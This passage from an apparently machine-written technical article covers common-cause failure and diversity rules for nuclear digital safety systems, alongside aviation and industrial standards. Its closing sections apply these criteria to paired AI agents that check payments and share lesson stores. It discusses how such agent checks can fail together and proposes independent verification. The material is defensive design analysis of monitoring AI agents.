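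4. Each part is reliable and available in the conditions in which the plant would need it.
5. Regular checks confirm that each part still works.

The third condition allows some sharing. The nuclear industry pointed out that a shared power supply may be harmless if losing power puts the equipment in its safe state. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff agreed and reworded the condition to cover only harmful failures. But the clause about tools covers even those that play no part in an emergency. A faulty calibration program, for example, could put the same wrong setting into two systems that have no components in common.

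None of the five conditions requires a measured amount of diversity. NUREG/CR-7007, a 2010 research report for the NRC, drew on experience in nuclear and other industries to recommend combinations of differences between systems. It also included a method for scoring how diverse a system is. The NRC warns its reviewers that nobody has benchmarked this method and that a score should not be the only evidence of adequate diversity. A convincing benchmark would have to compare scores with how often real systems fail together, but reactor protection systems fail too rarely to supply much data. In experiments with other programs, coding agents made the same mistake about circles in three programming languages, which is a further reason for caution.

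### Testing, backups and risk analysis

A company can also rule out a common-cause failure by testing, if the tests are thorough enough to find every hidden defect. They must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the program and every change between modes of operation. The company must run them on a system that accurately represents the one it will install. A device with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 combinations of inputs but more than a billion sequences of three combinations, so only very simple devices can qualify. An agent that reads ordinary text has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

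Reviewers will consider other techniques if the company explains which failures they prevent and how. One example is a watchdog timer, a separate device that puts the equipment in a safe state if the main software stops responding. For less important systems, the company can make a qualitative case based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience.

If a company cannot rule out a common-cause failure, it can limit the effects with an existing system, a new one, or an operator who has enough time to act by hand. The backup need not do the same job as the equipment that failed, as long as it keeps the plant safe. Manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the failure could affect, so that an operator's command does not pass through faulty software. A company may also show that it needs no backup because radiation would stay within set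 limits even if the failure coincided with an accident.

The newest option is a risk-informed analysis. The company assumes that the common-cause failure has happened and calculates how much this raises the risk of a serious accident. The NRC treats the failure as not risk significant if it adds less than 1 in 1 million a year to the frequency of damage to the reactor core, and less than 1 in 10 million a year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. If the failure meets both limits and the company shows that the plant keeps adequate safety margins, ordinary design and testing are enough.

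Suppose that a failure would disable a function that the plant needs once in 1,000 years, and that the remaining equipment would then fail to protect the core 1 time in 2,000. The added frequency of core damage is

0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005 a year,

or 1 in 2 million, which is within the limit. If the plant needed the function once in 100 years, the added frequency would be 1 in 200,000 and the company would have to do more.

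The industry objected that assuming a probability of 1, on top of other cautious assumptions such as those about fires, could distort the results. The NRC replied that there was too little experience with digital common-cause failures to estimate their probability with confidence, though a reviewer may accept a conservative figure below 1 if the company justifies it. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, still describes common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates as challenges. Assuming that the failure will happen is useful because it allows regulators to make a decision without a reliable estimate of its probability.

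### A claim limit of 1 in 10,000

Regulators elsewhere do discuss numbers. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) is a common position of 11 regulators and technical organisations from Belgium, Canada, China, Finland, Germany, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. All 11 agreed to the requirements it states with "shall". The NRC takes part in the task force's meetings and publishes the document as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for regulatory use.

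The numbers here are mostly probabilities of failure on demand, the chance that a protection system fails when it is needed. For a single software-based system, regulators are to treat any claim below 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, with "extreme caution". This is a claim limit, the lowest probability of failure that a regulator will normally accept. It reflects what developers can demonstrate, so a program may be much more reliable than that. The task force says that nobody can precisely measure the reliability of a computer-based system, and that most estimates come from expert judgment.

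#### Why the limit takes about 46,000 tests

Statistical testing can supply more direct evidence. The tester draws simulated emergencies at random from those that the system could face and counts failures. Suppose that the system fails on exactly 1 demand in 10,000. It passes one test with probability 0.9999 and n tests in a row with probability 0.9999ⁿ. For 99 percent confidence that the system is no worse than this, the tester needs enough tests that a system this bad would have at most a 1 percent chance of passing them all:

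0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,050.

The task force gives the figure as "of the order of 50,000". At one test a minute, the trial takes 32 days. Testing a claim of 1 in 1 million would take nearly nine years, so developers are tempted to reach such figures by multiplying the results for two systems.

A system that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail the trial. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a system must fail on no more than about 2.3 demands in a million, roughly 44 times fewer than the target allows. The result also depends on three assumptions: the tests match the conditions of real use, they are independent of one another, and the tester recognises every failure. Matching real conditions for a reactor may require a plant simulator, which itself needs checking.

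#### Two systems, or four weak ones

The task force warns against simply multiplying the failure probabilities of two diverse systems to get the probability that both fail. If either system can protect the plant alone, that probability can lie anywhere between zero and the failure probability of the more reliable system. Multiplication assumes that the systems fail independently, and no precise method can guarantee that they do. Developers therefore have to rely on good engineering practice, calculations for the extreme cases and cautious assumptions.

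The task force also forbids a developer from combining several weak systems to claim high reliability. Its example is four systems that each fail on 1 demand in 10, used in place of one that fails on 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the four failure rates does give 1 in 10,000, but if just 1 demand in 1,000 defeats all four systems, the combination fails at least ten times as often as claimed. Each diverse system must have software of the highest possible quality, and diversity cannot make up for missing evidence that a part meets its own specification.

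This rule may exclude some designs that would work. Instead of multiplying the failure probabilities of the four weak systems, a developer could run 46,050 tests on all four as a single unit. The result would include any overlapping failures that the tests exposed, but the rule as worded would still bar the claim. That is reasonable for a reactor, because four unreliable systems may have faults that depend on conditions the tests left out. When less is at stake, testing the whole combination is a sensible way to measure the benefit of diversity.

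### Different measurements before different programs

Functional diversity means reaching one safety goal through different measurements or principles. For example, one system might shut down a reactor when the temperature rises too far, and another when the pressure does. The task force requires developers to use functional diversity "whenever possible" in systems meant to be diverse. It also lists other good practices, including using separate teams, languages, tools and operating systems.

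A temperature system and a pressure system need different specifications, so an error about temperature won't necessarily affect both. The task force suggests that at least one of the two should do something simple, such as comparing a reading with a fixed limit. It also recommends considering a simple backup that doesn't use a computer if one of the systems does.

Functionally diverse systems can still fail together if they share an operating system or use the same model of "smart" sensor, which contains its own software. The preference for functional diversity also rests mainly on engineering judgment. The task force acknowledges that the scientific basis for choosing among kinds of diversity still needs research.

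The idea could apply to the paging mistake in IBM's agents. A second agent that also counted items page by page might stop at the same point as the first. A short program that queried the database for the total number of items and compared it with the number in the agent's list would expose the mistake. The program would not use the page limit, so a wrong lesson about page limits could not affect it.

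### Aircraft and industrial equipment

Civil aviation regulators give diverse software less direct credit. DO-178C, the standard normally followed to certify airborne software, calls the technique multiple-version dissimilar software. Developers usually use it as extra protection after each version has met the verification objectives for its level of criticality, because they generally cannot measure how dissimilar the versions are or how much protection they provide. A developer who changes the verification process because the versions differ has to show that the new process detects errors in each version as well as the usual one would. DO-178C also does not assign a failure rate to software developed to a given level, so developers cannot use it to get rates for each version and multiply them into a combined failure rate.

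Engineers can earn some credit when they plan the aircraft's systems as a whole. Under ARP4754A, a companion guideline, they normally develop a function to the highest level of rigour if its failure could cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to fail, they may develop both to the second-highest level instead. This reduces the work on each function but does not let engineers claim a lower failure rate.

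IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels, each about ten times more demanding than the one below. For systems that rarely have to act, level 2 means a failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and level 3 means one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Under the 2010 edition, two components whose design processes are good enough for level 2 may together count as good enough for level 3, if they are sufficiently independent and the safety function would fail only if both had a fault.

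The developer may take this step only once. Combining more level 2 components does not reach level 4, and the nuclear rules likewise do not count four weak systems as a strong one. The credit is also smaller than multiplying failure rates would suggest. Two rates of 1 in 100 multiply to 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold gain, whereas one level represents about a tenfold gain. This comparison is approximate because the levels also grade the quality of design work.

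IEC 61508 also ranks functional diversity above diverse programs written from one specification. For software at level 4, it "highly recommends" the first and "recommends" the second. At level 3, it recommends the first and makes no recommendation for or against the second.

### The industry's objections and the 2023 policy

The US nuclear industry argued that its regulator relied too heavily on diversity. Campbell (2022) presented this argument on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose members include plant operators and designers, in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*. A 1993 policy required companies to assume that digital common-cause failures would occur and, by Campbell's account, allowed them to address those failures only through diversity.

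Campbell's first objection was that a diverse backup requires more equipment, engineering and maintenance, and that the expense discourages plants from replacing obsolete controls with better digital ones. Campbell cited a utility where digital upgrades had cut the rate of emergency shutdowns associated with three types of control system by 74 to 95 percent. These were not safety systems, though, and a lower rate of shutdowns is weak evidence of whether a protection system would act in an emergency.

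The added complexity of diverse systems can also create new errors. Campbell cited aviation experts who had linked this complexity to errors that led to accidents. In a milder case, such an error delayed the Space Shuttle's first launch.

The argument about requirements is harder to answer. Research cited by Campbell found that mistakes in system requirements were the leading contributor to the nuclear plant events it examined. If a safety system and its backup follow the same mistaken requirement, engineers will build the mistake into both, and both will pass tests based on that requirement. In the experiments with separately written programs, ambiguous specifications produced some of the shared faults. But the argument applies mainly to programs written from the same specification. Functional diversity gives the two systems different requirements, although their designers may still misunderstand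 the plant in the same way.

Campbell wanted companies to be able to use modern hazard analysis, in which engineers systematically look for ways a system could become unsafe. In trials, teams using such methods found design errors that they had not known about and that earlier diversity analyses had failed to address. The researchers already knew of these errors, so the trials do not measure how many unknown errors the teams would have missed. Campbell presented hazard analysis as a way to complement diversity by identifying where a plant needs it.

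Four months later, in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the NRC's commissioners, on behalf of its staff, to let companies use risk analysis to justify their designs, even those in which no diverse system would start a safety function automatically. The NRC's *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs* kept everything the old policy allowed and added the risk-informed option.

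The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023, and Veil (2023) set out the revised policy for the staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*. A company must still assess its plant's diversity and successive layers of protection. It must then show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate each common-cause failure, or that the failure is not risk significant. It may rely on techniques other than diversity, but must give stronger evidence where the risk is greater. If a failure is risk significant and the company cannot show that its other measures are adequate, it must provide a diverse backup. The control room also still needs independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the company can show that a different approach is as safe.

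Diversity was once the expected remedy and is now the fallback when a company cannot justify another. This change does not show that diversity is ineffective, or that hazard analysis prevents common-cause failures more often. The ninth revision of the guidance put the policy into practice. The NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) records 35 public comments on the draft.

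The US rules may change again. A presidential order of May 2025 requires the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale, according to a notice from the commission (NRC, 2026). In March 2026 the commission also released drafts of two volumes titled *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NRC, 2026).

### Two pairs of agents under the nuclear criteria

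The task force says its positions still apply to AI that developers are considering for nuclear plants. They may not suit agents that handle invoices or write code, and no regulator requires operators of such agents to meet them. The criteria are still useful for examining what two agents share.

Suppose two agents, built on different models, check every large payment, and a wrong payment goes out only if both approve it. In one design, the agents read the same lesson store. In the other, they have separate stores, but a single model writes the lessons for both.

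| NRC condition | Different models, one store | Different models, separate stores, one lesson writer |
|---|---|---|
| Each part can do the job alone | Met if each agent can judge a payment without the other | Met on the same terms |
| No common components or common vulnerabilities | Not met, because both agents rely on the store | Doubtful, because the models may share errors and the stores may contain the same wrong lesson |
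| No shared resource whose failure could defeat both | Not met if one wrong lesson could mislead both | Met by the stores, but data feeds and instructions need checking too |
| No shared tool whose failure could affect both | Not met if one model maintains the store | Not met, because the lesson writer serves both stores |

The remaining conditions, on reliability and regular checks, depend on how well the agents work and how the operator runs them.

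The comparison with a reactor is imperfect because the "memory" in the NRC's list is a computer component, which fails if it loses or corrupts data. A lesson store can return exactly what a model wrote and still mislead both agents. NRC staff recognised this kind of problem when the industry asked why a one-way data link out of a safety system needed analysis. They answered that failures can come from shared information as well as from the communication process. The risk from shared information is one reason for the rules that separate a reactor's protection system from its ordinary controls.

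In the second design, the lesson writer resembles a maintenance tool because it does not check payments itself but changes how both agents check later ones. Separate stores therefore remove one shared component, but the agents still share the lesson writer. Using a second model to write one set of lessons would at least partly fix this. Even then, the operator would struggle to show that the agents have no common vulnerabilities, because leading models from different developers share many of their errors.

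An easier change is to let only one of the agents read lessons. Then no wrong lesson could mislead both, whichever model wrote it. The agent without lessons would probably make more mistakes, but that may be acceptable for a checker, especially if its usual mistake is to reject a good payment.

The operator could not use diversity, as the NRC understands it, to rule out a common-cause failure in either design, and would have to consider the other options. The simplest would be a conventional program that compares each payment with the original invoice after both agents have approved it. A person could also make this comparison, but not from a summary written by one of the agents, because they would still depend on what the agents reported, much like a plant operator whose only display runs on the faulty software.

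The risk-informed route suits fleets in which agents work on separate tasks and no second agent checks the result. The operator assumes that a wrong lesson has entered the store and estimates how much damage it would do before anyone noticed. If 1,000 agents each issue ten refunds a day and the operator would discover a mistake within a day, at most 10,000 refunds would be wrong. An operator who can afford to lose that many does not need partitions for this purpose. Unlike damage to a reactor core, however, such losses have no agreed limit, so each operator has to choose one.

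Statistical testing is also easier for agents than for reactors, because a fleet can do thousands of real tasks a day. Most agents make too many mistakes to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but showing a rate below 1 in 100 with 99 percent confidence takes only 459 tasks without a failure. But the evidence applies only to the system that was tested. Every new lesson can change how an agent behaves, so an operator who updates the store after each task is always running an untested system. To make any claim about reliability, the operator would have to freeze the store, test the agents with it, and release later lessons as a new version with its own test.
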